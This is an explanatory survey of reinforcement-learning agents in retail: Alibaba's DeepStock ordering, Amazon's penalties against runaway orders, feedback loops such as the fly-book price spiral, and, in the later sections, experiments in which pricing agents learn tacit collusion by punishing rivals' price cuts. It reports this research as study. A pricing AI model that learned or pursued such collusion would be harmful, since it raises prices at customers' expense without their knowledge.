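Amazon's agent outputs an order quantity. Madeka and colleagues rejected a target level because base-stock rules are not optimal when customers leave and lead times vary. Alibaba's researchers kept the target but let a network choose it. Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *DeepStock*, define the order as:

order = max(learned target − total inventory, 0)

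The learned target can depend on everything in the state, including when each delivery is due. If the best order for the shop with 65 units is 20 instead of 26, the network can output a target of 85. The formula can therefore produce any order, and Amazon's objection to a fixed target does not apply. The formula does change where learning starts, because even a poorly trained network with a roughly constant target will order less when stock is high.

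Xie and colleagues call this a policy regularization, and they add another that ties orders to demand. The network outputs five coefficients. The system multiplies them by recent demand, longer-term demand, a near forecast, a longer forecast and a constant, respectively, and adds the results. Suppose the two demand figures and two forecasts are 20, 18, 24 and 22 units a day, the constant is 1, and the coefficients are 1, 0, 2, 1 and 5. The sum is 20 + 0 + 48 + 22 + 5 = 95. When Alibaba combines the two regularizations, this sum becomes the target, so the shop with 65 units orders 30. For a product that sells a hundred times as fast, the same coefficients produce a target nearly a hundred times as high. One network can therefore handle both bestsellers and slow sellers, whereas Alibaba's earlier agents needed a separate model for each group of similar products.

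The target formula also reduced the amount of tuning needed. In a test on artificial data, Xie and colleagues counted how many combinations of settings they had to try before each algorithm beat Amazon's method. With the formula, the number fell from 17 to 11 for deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and from 32 to 7 for proximal policy optimization. The formula keeps inventory within a narrower range, so the agent visits each situation more often and learns its value faster. The test used only ten product histories for training and ten for checking, and Amazon's method tends to overfit when histories are few. In another test with the same number of histories but correlated demand, Amazon's method performed slightly better.

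Alibaba judges policies by stockout rate, the share of days that end with an empty shelf, and by turnover time, the average leftover stock divided by average daily sales. On later data from 5,000 real products, the actor-critic agent without regularization had a stockout rate 10.1 percentage points higher and a turnover time 6.1 days longer than the version with both types of regularization. The best version of Amazon's method had a stockout rate 2.2 points higher than Alibaba's agent but a turnover time 2.8 days shorter. Alibaba treats one point of stockouts as equal to about two days of turnover, so it preferred its own agent. A firm that valued a point at less than about 1.3 days would have preferred Amazon's method.

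DeepStock's training simulator assumes a fixed lead time for each product. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the agent could therefore keep too little stock if real lead times vary a lot, but they found that improving training on a simple model helped more than making the model more realistic. Their main evidence is that the deployed agent works, which doesn't show how much a more realistic simulator would help.

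### From a pilot to every product on Tmall

Alibaba reports three comparisons with its earlier ordering systems.

| Period and products | Compared with | Turnover time | Stockout rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024, 10% of international products | The other 90%, before and after | −9.53 days | −0.83 points |
| April 2025, all international products | Simulated incumbent | −1 day | No distinguishable change |
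| April 2025, 87% of domestic products | Simulated incumbent | −2 days | No distinguishable change |
| July–August 2025, international products | Same months of 2024 | −20% | Not noticeably worse |

The pilot has the largest effect and a concurrent comparison group, but Alibaba hand-picked the pilot's products because they were doing badly and had a lot of room to improve. Products in a bad spell often recover under any policy, and comparing them with products that were doing well does not correct for that recovery. The 9.53 days are therefore a poor guide to the agent's likely effect on an average product.

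By April 2025 too few products remained on the old system for the same kind of comparison. Alibaba instead simulated the orders the old system would have placed, using that month's actual delivery times and ordering intervals rather than the fixed delivery times used in training. This method compares real results with simulated ones, so any error in the simulation counts as an effect of the agent. Demand on days when a product was out of stock is one likely source of error.

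Still, the April results cover nearly all products, and the pattern is plausible. Domestic products gained more partly because their old system used a simpler search for the best order. Turnover time fell by about four days for the fastest-selling domestic products and by 0.64 days for the slowest. Assuming an average inventory worth 5 billion yuan, Alibaba estimates that it needed 350 million yuan less stock and saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs.

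The summer comparison also has no concurrent control. Alibaba chose two months without major promotions, but changes in suppliers, products or demand between 2024 and 2025 could explain part of the 20%. The comparison is more useful as a check on stability, because the period included several retrainings of the agent, which Alibaba aims to retrain about every six weeks. By October 2025 the agent was ordering all the stock that Alibaba manages on Tmall, more than 100,000 products in about 20 main warehouses. Rawat considers this the clearest public case of a learned policy running an entire replenishment operation.

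### Penalizing orders that make no sense

An agent can perform well for months without learning how to act sensibly in situations it has not met. Maggiar and colleagues at Amazon addressed this by using proven properties of the best ordering policy when sales are lost. Under that policy, one more unit in stock or in transit should reduce today's order, but by no more than one unit. A recently ordered unit should reduce today's order at least as much as a unit already on the shelf.

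During training, the researchers subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the network broke these rules. If one extra unit of stock raised the order by 0.3 units, the penalty was 0.3² = 0.09, multiplied by a large constant. The software that differentiates through the simulator also measures how the order responds to stock, so the check takes little extra computation.

Maggiar and colleagues tested the penalties in a simulation based on sales at an Ecuadorian grocery chain. The agents trained on 26 weeks of 2013 that included no Christmas, then placed orders for a period starting in January 2014 that included several Christmases and the earthquake of April 2016. For each size of training set, the researchers trained 200 agents with penalties and 200 without. When the agents trained on 1,000 products, the median reward was almost the same, 2,200 with penalties and 2,198 without. But the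 mean without penalties was about −735,000 because a few agents failed catastrophically.

In one such run, the earthquake caused a surge in demand and the agent responded with large orders. These raised its inventory far above any level in its training data, and at such levels the network's outputs were essentially noise. For some products, a higher stock level led to a larger order, which raised the stock further, so purchases kept growing. In a real supply chain, suppliers might also mistake such orders for customer demand and increase their own orders. The agent trained on the same products with penalties did not enter this loop.

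DeepStock's formula makes the same failure less likely but does not rule it out. An extra unit of stock lowers the order unless it also raises the learned target by at least one unit, and the formula allows a network to learn such a target. The penalties do not rule out the failure either, because they apply only to situations that the agent visits in training. Maggiar and colleagues preferred penalties to building a full ordering rule into the network because a small change in how a supply chain works can make an exactly correct rule wrong.

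## Runaway feedback: when an agent changes the data it learns from

After an earthquake in Maggiar and colleagues' simulation, one agent's large orders raised its stock, and the higher stock led it to order even more. In all runaway feedback, an agent's action changes its later input, and that change makes its next error bigger than the last.

Ordinary drift in demand, such as the change in a shop's sales when a school opens next door, happens whatever policy the shop follows. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies the opposite case, in which the data change only when the firm changes its model, so the same model always produces the same data. Businesses usually face both kinds of change. A firm can tell them apart by running two policies at once in comparable stores. Drift affects both groups of stores alike, so a gap that keeps widening between them comes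 from the policies.

### The gain around the loop

The gain is the factor by which one pass through the feedback loop multiplies an error. With a gain of 0.5, an error of 10 becomes 5, then 2.5, and eventually dies out. With a gain of 1.1, the same error becomes 11, then 12.1, and doubles about every seven passes. A negative gain means that each correction overshoots. At −0.5 the error goes from 10 to −5 to 2.5, and at −1.5 it goes from 10 to −15 to 22.5. A loop amplifies errors when the absolute value of the gain is above 1 and damps them when it is below 1.

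A damped loop can still settle in a bad place. Take the shop from the first section, whose customers want 15, 26 and 31 units on successive days. Suppose these three days repeat, and the shop always sets its stock to its average recorded sales. With 20 units on the shelf, its sales averaged 18.3. With 18.3 units the average falls to 17.2, and then to 16.5. For stock levels between 15 and 26, the rule is:

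next stock = (15 + 2 × current stock) / 3

The stock's distance from 15 shrinks by a third each round, so the gain is 2/3 and the stock settles at 15. True demand averages 24, so the shop ends up losing nine sales a day. But its forecasts have become perfect, because it expects to sell 15 units and sells 15.

In this loop, the agent's own actions select its future data, and the shop can break it alone by overstocking on a few days to see the full demand. Other loops depend on how people respond to the agent. Rivals adjust their bids or prices, and sellers whose demand models leave out the rival's price can push each other's prices up. Customers change their expectations, as in Rawat's simulation, where a generous discount lowered demand later. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers risky. The high rate makes default more likely,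 and a default then appears to confirm the bank's estimate. A short experiment may miss these loops because it can end before rivals and customers respond.

### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011, two booksellers on Amazon gave a clear example of amplification. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen (2011) describes how a member of his laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

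Eisen watched the page and worked out both sellers' rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each cycle therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days. On the day of the discovery, bordeebook's copy cost about $2.20 million. Ten cycles bring that to about $23.70 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

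Each rule makes sense if the rival's price doesn't change. Profnath wanted the lowest price by a small margin. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed a markup. Together, the rules had a gain above 1. With profnath undercutting by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would have made prices climb.

On April 19, profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. This lowered the price but apparently did not change the factor by which each round of repricing multiplied it. *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (Anderson, 2011) reported the book at $237.19 on April 23, and CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) reported $976.98 two days later.

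These were fixed rules, not learning agents, with no reward and multipliers that never changed. In *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies*, Hern (2012) quotes the Financial Times on third-party pricing software that lets a seller stay, for example, exactly $1 below its rivals. An agent trained on profit would at least have received no reward for a copy priced at a million dollars, although it would have had to try lower prices to find a better one. Fixed rules that react to each other are enough to cause a spiral, and trading programs that react to one another's orders can contribute to market crashes in a similar way.

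### Alibaba's bidding agents

The best-measured case involving learning agents is a milder one, in which the agents reduced one another's gains. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding* (2018), Zhao, Qiu and colleagues gave each advertiser on Alibaba's shopping search its own deep Q-network. Once an hour, each agent chose a multiplier based on the remaining budget, the time of day, and recent clicks and costs. Its bid in each auction was the multiplier times the predicted chance that a click would lead to a purchase, so a multiplier of 100 and a chance of 2% gave a bid of 2. The agents trained in a simulator built from the logs of earlier auctions, because Alibaba could not afford many random bids on the live site.

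These agents' gain over the platform's fixed keyword bids fell from 35.04% with ten separate advertisers to 6.29% with a thousand competing ones. Rawat attributes the drop to the competing bids, but Zhao and colleagues write only that competition could be the reason. The two tests used different sets of ads, and results for the ten single ads ranged from −9.79% to +65.19%, so their average is an unreliable baseline. Clicks in the larger test also cost 3.36% less than under the old system, so if the agents did bid up prices, they did not push them above the old level.

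The effect of a shared reward is easier to interpret because both versions bid for the same thousand ads. The gain with the shared reward was 13.01%. Cost per click was only 0.74% lower than under the old system, but the share of clicks that led to a purchase rose by 12.62%, compared with 3.12% without the shared reward, perhaps because the agents competed less for clicks that were worth more to another advertiser. A second Alibaba project, *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (2018), grouped advertisers into clusters with one agent per cluster and also found that coordinated agents did better overall than purely self-interested ones.

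The thousand-ad test lasted one day, February 5, 2018. A one-day test can show that agents interfere with one another, but not whether the interference would grow as each day's bids became the next day's training data. Alibaba could impose a shared reward because it ran every agent, but competing firms that each train their own agents cannot.

### Orders that swing more at each step

In a supply chain, errors can grow from firm to firm as well as from day to day. Suppose a shop sells 20 units a day, has a lead time of three days and follows the base-stock rule, with a target of four days' demand and no safety stock. One day it sells 22 and forecasts that demand will stay at 22. Its target rises from 80 to 88, so it orders 22 units to replace what it sold and 8 more to reach the new target, 30 in all. If its supplier follows the same rule and forecasts demand of 30 a day, the supplier orders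 70, and the next firm up orders 270. Each firm multiplies the rise by five, from 2 to 10, then 50, then 250. Real firms smooth their forecasts over many days, which lowers the multiplier.

This is the bullwhip effect. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) measures it as the variance of orders divided by the variance of demand, and gives an example with a ratio of 7.68. Orders can lead to more orders when a supplier runs out and delivers late, because a buyer with an empty shelf may order again. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings in a Multi-Echelon Supply Chain* (2026) recounts experiments in which people reordered this way because they did not fully count the units already on order. Orders kept swinging even when the experimenters told every player the distribution of demand, kept prices constant and removed the need to batch orders or ration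 stock.

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced the human players in the Beer Game with language models, programs that are trained on large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. The Beer Game is a classroom exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each place one order a week. Shipments typically take two weeks. Only the retailer sees customer demand, which starts at 4 units a week and jumps to 8. Players pay for holding stock and for filling orders late.

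A small model, Qwen-3 4B, ran the supply chain at 77% lower cost than student teams, but its results varied widely across 30 identical 25-week games. Orders varied little at the retailer and far more at the distributor and factory, and the spread widened over the weeks. This also happened when customers bought exactly 4 units every week, so changes in demand could not have been the cause. Small early differences altered stock and backlogs, which altered later orders. Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer did not help. Long and colleagues conclude that the model's ordering policy was poor as well as noisy, with errors such as ignoring stock in transit.

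They then trained the model by reinforcement learning. The model played groups of complete games, and each decision became more likely if the costs that followed were lower than in the group's other games. In a separate test, they left the model untrained but limited each player's spending to twice total customer demand.

| Version of the agents | Average cost | Variation between games | Costliest game |
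|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with spending limit | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| One model trained on all four positions | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training a separate model for each position on that position's own costs gave worse results than no training. The jointly trained model in the table also learned from each position's own costs, from the week of the decision onward. The main difference was that it pooled experience from all four positions, so the separate models may have failed because they lacked this pooled experience. Long and colleagues instead attribute the failure to the lack of system-wide cost information. Independent firms would find it hard to arrange either pooled experience or system-wide cost information, since both require sharing data along the chain.

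None of these agents kept learning during the 30 test games. The experiment therefore shows errors growing through stock and orders, not through retraining.

### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues provide the theory for feedback loops that run through retraining. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts, an idea that *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) traces to 1928 work on economic forecasting. In their setup, a firm repeatedly deploys a model, collects the resulting data, and fits a new model to those data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

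Whether retraining reaches such a point depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ is how sharply the prediction error rises, at a minimum, as the parameters move away from their best values. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most:

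ε × β / γ

If this expression is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks by at least a constant factor each round. The expression is an upper bound on the gain, so a loop may still settle when it is above 1, but some never do. For squared prediction error, β and γ are equal, so only ε matters. In the shop that stocks its average sales, stocking one unit less lowers average recorded sales by 2/3 of a unit. So ε is 2/3, and the shop settles, as the theorem predicts.

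It settles at 15. A stable model predicts well on the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues separately define a performatively optimal model as one that has the lowest error when its own effect on the data is included, and show that the two can differ. The shop's error is already zero, so even this stricter standard wouldn't help. The shop has to measure something other than how well it predicts recorded sales.

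*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows how retraining can fail when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. Its simplest example works like a traffic forecast. If the forecast chance of congestion is at least one half, drivers stay away and the road is clear. If it is lower, they come and the road jams. A service that retrains only on the latest day will forecast 0, then 1, then 0, and be completely wrong every day. If it retrains on all days so far, its forecast moves toward one half, and the daily error falls from 1 to about one half.

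Their general result covers any learning method whose average error approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the firm picks at random among the successive models such a method produces, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and the approximation improves with more rounds. The result extends to several learners at once and to people who react to the whole history of models. It guarantees that no single fixed model would have predicted better on the data the mixture produced. Meeting that standard does not ensure profit, and the shop that sells 15 units a day meets it.

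### What the remedies change

A price bound stops a spiral at a level the firm chooses in advance. Victor Rosenman, who ran a company that sold repricing software, told CNN that ceilings and floors would have prevented the Amazon episode. With a ceiling of $200, the gain would still have been above 1, so the book would have climbed to $200 and stayed there, a bad but harmless price. The spending limit in the Beer Game did more, because it also prevented the panic orders that set off later swings. Such a limit is harder to set when demand is uncertain, because a tight one also blocks justified large orders. Long and colleagues elsewhere report only a 3% saving from a budget limit with the same model, compared with 22% in the test above, so the benefit may depend heavily on the details.

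Rate limits work well on loops that overshoot and poorly on loops that run in one direction. Suppose the agent takes only a fraction η of each step it would otherwise take. If the original gain is g, the new gain is:

1 − η × (1 − g)

With g = −1.5, half steps change the gain to −0.25, so a loop that was diverging now settles. With the booksellers' gain of 1.268, half steps reduce it to 1.134. The price still grows exponentially, but it doubles every five or six days instead of every three, which mainly gives a person more time to notice.

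Retraining less often lets the firm collect more data under one policy and gives customers time to respond before the next update. This reduces noise but doesn't lower the theorem's gain, which already assumes unlimited data from each model. If that gain is above 1, the same damage takes twice as long when the firm retrains half as often. The firm also adapts more slowly to genuine drift.

Training against rivals that adapt addresses the cause more directly, provided the simulated rivals respond as real ones would. Alibaba's shared reward and the jointly trained ordering model are the best results of this kind, and in both cases one party controlled every agent. The four separately trained ordering models suggest that learning in the same chain is not enough. Meta's bidding agent, as Rawat describes it, instead treats competing campaigns as a fixed part of the environment and makes only small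 changes to an existing bidding rule. During data collection, its bids vary randomly by at most 50% either side of the usual bid. Small changes give rivals little to react to, which makes it safer to treat them as fixed, but also limit what the agent can gain.

Few, if any, public incidents of runaway feedback involve a confirmed learning agent. The fly book incident is in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of failures, although neither seller's program learned anything. Outsiders usually see only prices or orders, which can look the same whether they come from a fixed rule or a learned policy. Eisen could identify the booksellers' rules because the multipliers repeated to several decimal places, but an agent that kept updating its policy would leave no such pattern. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what investigators would need to find a cause, including activity logs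 and system documentation, and recommends that firms keep these records and provide them on request. Neither Amazon nor the two sellers answered CNN's questions about the fly book.

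## The standard experiment on learned collusion between pricing agents

The two booksellers pushed each other's prices so high that nobody was likely to buy. Pricing agents can also raise prices to a level that customers still pay, so the sellers gain at the customers' expense. Economists have mostly studied this in the simulated market that Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) built for *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Much of the later work uses the same market with one part changed.

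### Agreement, tacit collusion and merely high prices

Competitors in a cartel agree on a price, and competition law punishes the agreement. In tacit collusion, firms keep prices high without communicating, because each expects that cutting its price would start a price war that costs it more than the cut earns. Customers pay the same as under a cartel, but a court has no act of agreement to find.

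Prices can also be high because firms are bad at setting them. A seller that has never properly tested a lower price may not know that undercutting its rivals would be profitable. Economists call high prices genuine collusion if the threat of retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable, and spurious collusion if undercutting would be profitable but the firms have not learned this.

The difference affects how long high prices are likely to last. Calvano and colleagues argue that spurious collusion should worry regulators less, because firms would soon drop software that plainly fails to maximize profit. They doubt a 2008 result by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak for this reason. In that simulation, Q-learning firms restricted output, which kept prices up. They restricted it even more when they cared only about today's profit and had no memory, which left them unable to punish a rival's price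 cut.

### The market and its payoffs

Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. In every period they set their prices, p₁ and p₂, at the same time. The first firm then sells:

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 is each product's quality. The 0.25 measures how different the products are, and a smaller number would make customers switch more readily to the cheaper one. The final 1 represents customers who buy neither product, so q₁ is the firm's share of all potential customers. The firm's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

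If both firms charge 1.473, each exponential is about 8.23. Each firm sells 8.23/17.46, or 0.471, and earns 0.473 × 0.471 = 0.223. The same calculation gives the other payoffs:

| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 1.925 | 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| 1.60 | 1.925 | 0.407 | 0.171 |

The first row is the Nash price, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price in a single round. The second is the monopoly price, which maximizes the firms' joint profit. The monopoly price is hard to maintain because, as the third row shows, a firm that cuts to 1.60 earns 0.070 more that period and halves its rival's profit. The best cut, to about 1.66, would raise its profit slightly further, to 0.412.

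When the firms set prices repeatedly, a price cut can be punished. Suppose that after the cut both firms charge the Nash price for one period, then return to 1.925. The firm that cut its price loses 0.114 in profit during that period, which is more than the 0.070 it gained, even if it values next period's profit at only 95% of today's. A one-period price war is therefore enough to deter the cut, provided that both firms expect it.

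### How the agents learn

Each firm uses a Q-learning agent with a table, like the one in the first section. The agent chooses among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43, just below the Nash price, to 1.97, just above the monopoly price. Its state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 table entries. An agent needs at least one period of memory to respond to a rival's price cut.

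The learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. In period t, each agent picks a random price with probability e^(−0.000004t). This probability starts at 100%, falls to about 67% after 100,000 periods, and is below 2% after a million. Through random choices alone, an agent visits each entry about 20 times on average. The agents see only prices and their own profits. They exchange no messages and know nothing about the demand formula.

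Watkins and Dayan's proof does not cover rivals that learn, so Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and checked the results afterwards. They treated a session as finished when neither agent's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods, and nearly all sessions met this criterion. In about half of them, each agent's strategy was a best reply to the other's at the prices they settled on. On average, the agents gave up only 0.2% of the profit they could have earned.

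### How high the prices go

The collusion index puts the average price on a scale from the Nash price, 0, to the monopoly price, 1:

collusion index = (average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473)

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs of agents in this market and found an average index of 0.67. This corresponds to a price of about 1.78 (1.473 + 0.67 × 0.452), which is 21% above the Nash price.

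Calvano and colleagues used the same scale for profits instead of prices and found 0.85, which agrees with the price result. Profit changes little as the price approaches the monopoly level, so at a price of 1.78 each firm earns 0.323, which is 87% of the way from the competitive profit of 0.223 to the monopoly profit of 0.337. Studies use both indices, but in this market the profit index is higher for the same outcome and makes collusion look more severe.

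### The forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested whether undercutting would be profitable by taking two trained agents and forcing one to cut its price for one period. The other agent followed its learned strategy throughout, and the first returned to its own in the next period.

When two agents have settled at a price of 1.78 and the researchers force one down to 1.58, that agent earns about 0.355 that period, a gain of 0.032. In the next period, its rival cuts its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.55, and the first agent charges about the same. Each now earns about 0.254, 0.069 less than before the first cut. Prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Over the whole episode, the first agent loses 3% to 4% of its discounted profit. Across all sessions, more than 95% of such cuts were unprofitable.

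Calvano and colleagues interpret this as genuine collusion, in which the agents have learned to punish a price cut and then return to cooperation. The response to a small forced cut supports their interpretation, because both agents go below the forced price before their prices recover. If prices were merely drifting back to their resting point, there would be no obvious reason for them to fall further first.

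The experiment also included agents for which punishment could not work. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35, which gave future losses little weight, reduced the profit index to 0.16. Rounding the Nash price up to the next price on the list would alone produce an index of 0.12. Agents without memory also priced close to the competitive level. So the agents could learn to compete, and high prices appeared mainly when agents could remember a price cut and gave enough weight to its future consequences.

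Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, but they dispute that the cut was a punishment.

### Changing the market

Calvano and colleagues then changed the market in several ways, usually without adjusting how the agents learned.

| Market | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
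| One firm's cost is half the other's | 0.76 |
| Random demand, moderate swings | 0.80 |
| Random demand, larger swings | 0.70 |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | below 0.60 |
| 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 0.70 |

More firms make collusion harder in theory, but part of the drop in the table comes from poorer learning. With four firms, each agent's learning table has more than 750,000 entries, yet the agents explored for no longer than they did with fewer firms. When the researchers gave agents in three-firm markets more time to explore, the index recovered to about 0.75. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was common between two sellers but almost never occurred among four.

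Unequal costs mattered less than economists might have expected. The firms have to settle on two prices instead of one, and the agents managed this by giving the less efficient firm more than a proportional share of the gain. But these costs stayed constant, and Calvano and colleagues did not test costs that fluctuate separately for each firm. Such fluctuations could make collusion harder, because if one firm cuts its price when its supplies become cheaper, its rival may mistake the cut for cheating and start a price war.

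In the table's random-demand case, the agents set prices without seeing the level of demand. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) points out, however, that airlines, hotels and online platforms use systems that adjust prices to changing market conditions. A firm that sees high demand before setting its price has more reason to undercut, because it will win more customers than usual and its rivals will probably punish it when demand is back to normal. In a 1986 model by the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner, a cartel may therefore have to charge less than the monopoly price when demand is high to keep cheating unprofitable.

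The random entrant weakened the apparent punishments more than any of the other changes did. Fewer than 10% of the sessions with the entrant ended with each agent playing a best reply to the other's strategy, and a forced price cut was often profitable.

The effect of a finer price grid is less settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained agents for two million periods in every case and found that the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. An index of 0.24 on prices corresponds to about 0.37 on profits, well below the 0.70 in the table. The length of training may explain some of the gap. With 100 prices, each agent's Q-table has a million entries, so two million periods allow an average of only two updates per entry, whereas Calvano and colleagues ran each session until it was stable. Even with 200 prices, the average price stayed above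 the Nash price.

### Taking turns

Competing firms rarely change their prices at the same moment. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two Q-learning agents take turns setting prices, so that each price stood for two periods. The products are identical and cost nothing to make, and every customer buys the cheaper one. Total demand is 1 − p, so the monopoly price is 0.5, and each firm earns a profit of 0.125 when both charge it.

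An agent's state is only its rival's current price. With seven possible prices, its table has 49 entries instead of 3,375. It updates an entry toward:

profit now + δ × profit after the rival's reply + δ² × best Q at its own next turn

Here δ is the discount factor. The middle term is there because the agent has to keep its price while the rival responds.

Firms in this market can undercut each other one step at a time until the price is so low that one of them jumps back up and the process restarts, which economists call an Edgeworth cycle. Competition therefore does not simply drive the price to cost. Klein's benchmark is the most competitive of these cycles, in which each firm earns an average profit of about 0.061 when there are seven possible prices.

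When the agents had few prices to choose from, they often settled on a fixed price above this benchmark and punished a forced price cut. With more prices, they increasingly fell into cycles instead. One likely reason is that more closely spaced prices let a firm take the whole market while giving up less of its margin. The average price in these cycles was still above the competitive level, but the agents' strategies were generally not best replies to each other. Much of the genuine collusion had therefore given way to something closer to the spurious kind.

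### Why studies of deep learning agents disagree

Calvano and colleagues chose the table because it has few settings and is easy to interpret, but a firm would be more likely to use a neural network. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares tabular agents with deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the market described above and in two markets with identical products, one with limited capacity. The deep agents generally settled closer to the Nash price than the tabular ones, and prices tended to be lower still when the two firms used different deep algorithms.

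One explanation for the high prices is how the agents update their estimates. A tabular agent changes only the entry for the price it charged, so its estimates for other prices can stay wrong for a long time. John Asker and colleagues found that high prices largely disappeared when agents updated their estimates for every price in every period, by calculating what each price would have earned. A neural network does a little of this automatically, because each update also shifts its estimates for nearby prices.

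But Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2024), in *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets*, found that the same two deep algorithms did learn to collude. They modeled two airlines, each with a fixed number of seats to sell before departure. In theory, collusion should break down in such a market. Nobody can punish a price cut on the last day, so both airlines will cut then. Because they will cut on the last day regardless, the threat of doing so can't deter a cut the day before, and the same argument applies to every earlier day. The agents colluded anyway, and when one was forced to cut its price, the other punished it. This held under many training settings, and prices became competitive only when the researchers deliberately made the learning targets unstable.

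The algorithm alone therefore cannot explain the disagreement. Friedrich and colleagues' agents sold one flight after another against the same opponent, so they could learn to start every new sale at a high price. Deng and colleagues' agents competed in a market with no end date and no fixed stock to sell. The two studies also measure collusion differently. Friedrich and colleagues calculate their index from profits, while Deng and colleagues emphasize how close prices came to the Nash level.

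The same algorithm can produce opposite results in nearly the same market. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports that PPO reached a profit index above 0.8 in Calvano and colleagues' market, whereas Deng and colleagues found that it priced close to the Nash level under the same kind of demand. Frick's PPO agents charged high prices regardless of what the rival did. A rival could profit by undercutting them, so different settings or longer training might well have brought their prices down.

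Most of these experiments also give both agents identical settings, which independent firms would choose only by chance. When Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, let the settings differ, it was rare for all the agents to earn more than the competitive profit. High profits returned when the researchers used a more complex agent that also learned to model its rivals' behavior. Deng and colleagues found that deep agents quickly outperformed tabular agents that had already finished training. This is another source of instability, because a firm colluding through a tabular agent could lose profit to a rival that switched to a deep one.

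### Can agents learn fast enough to matter?

Calvano and colleagues' sessions lasted between about 400,000 and several million periods. If a firm changes its price once an hour, a million periods take 114 years. No firm would wait that long, and the market would have changed well before the agents finished.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise well before the agents' strategies settle, so customers could be paying more in the meantime. They also point out that firms can train their agents in a simulator first. However, an agent that has learned to coordinate with one partner does not coordinate well with a new one.

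Frick tested the third reply, that better algorithms learn faster. The agents in the study used soft actor-critic, which let them charge any price within a range and learn how much to experiment in each situation. They could reach high prices in about 50,000 periods, which is just under six years if prices are set hourly. For an agent that sets prices daily, like the one on Tmall, 50,000 periods would be 137 years.

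The faster agents also colluded less. Their profit index averaged about 0.30 over 100 runs and ranged from 0.10 to 0.60. An index of 0.30 corresponds to a price of only about 1.56 if both firms charge the same steady price. Agents choosing at random from the allowed range would score 0.40, because most of that range lies above the Nash price.

Frick then repeated the forced-cut test, and 36% of the cuts were unprofitable. This is weak evidence of punishment on its own, because the share was 41% after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the Nash level. The price paths are more convincing. After an unprofitable cut, the rival responded by lowering its price for about one period, and then both prices rose gradually. When a cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few thousandths or hundredths of a percent, which a firm with noisy sales data would probably never detect.

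With three firms, the average index was about 0.25 and learning took about as long. With four, the agents took about 100,000 periods to develop punishments that deterred a sizable share of price cuts. The PPO agents were the fastest in the study, reaching high prices in about 5,000 periods, or seven months of hourly pricing. Their high prices did not depend on punishment, so a rival could have profited by undercutting them.

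## Why the prices stay high: punishment, coupling or incomplete learning

Q-learning agents in the standard experiment reliably end up with high prices, but economists disagree about why they stay high. The remedy depends on the reason. If agents avoid price cuts because rivals would retaliate, a regulator can try to weaken the retaliation, but this would not help if the agents have failed to learn that price cuts are profitable.

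The argument of Calvano and colleagues for genuine collusion has four steps:

1. Each agent can detect a rival's price cut, because its state includes the rival's last price.
2. It retaliates by lowering its own price.
3. The retaliation costs the rival more than the cut earned.
4. Undercutting therefore does not pay, and this is why prices stay high.

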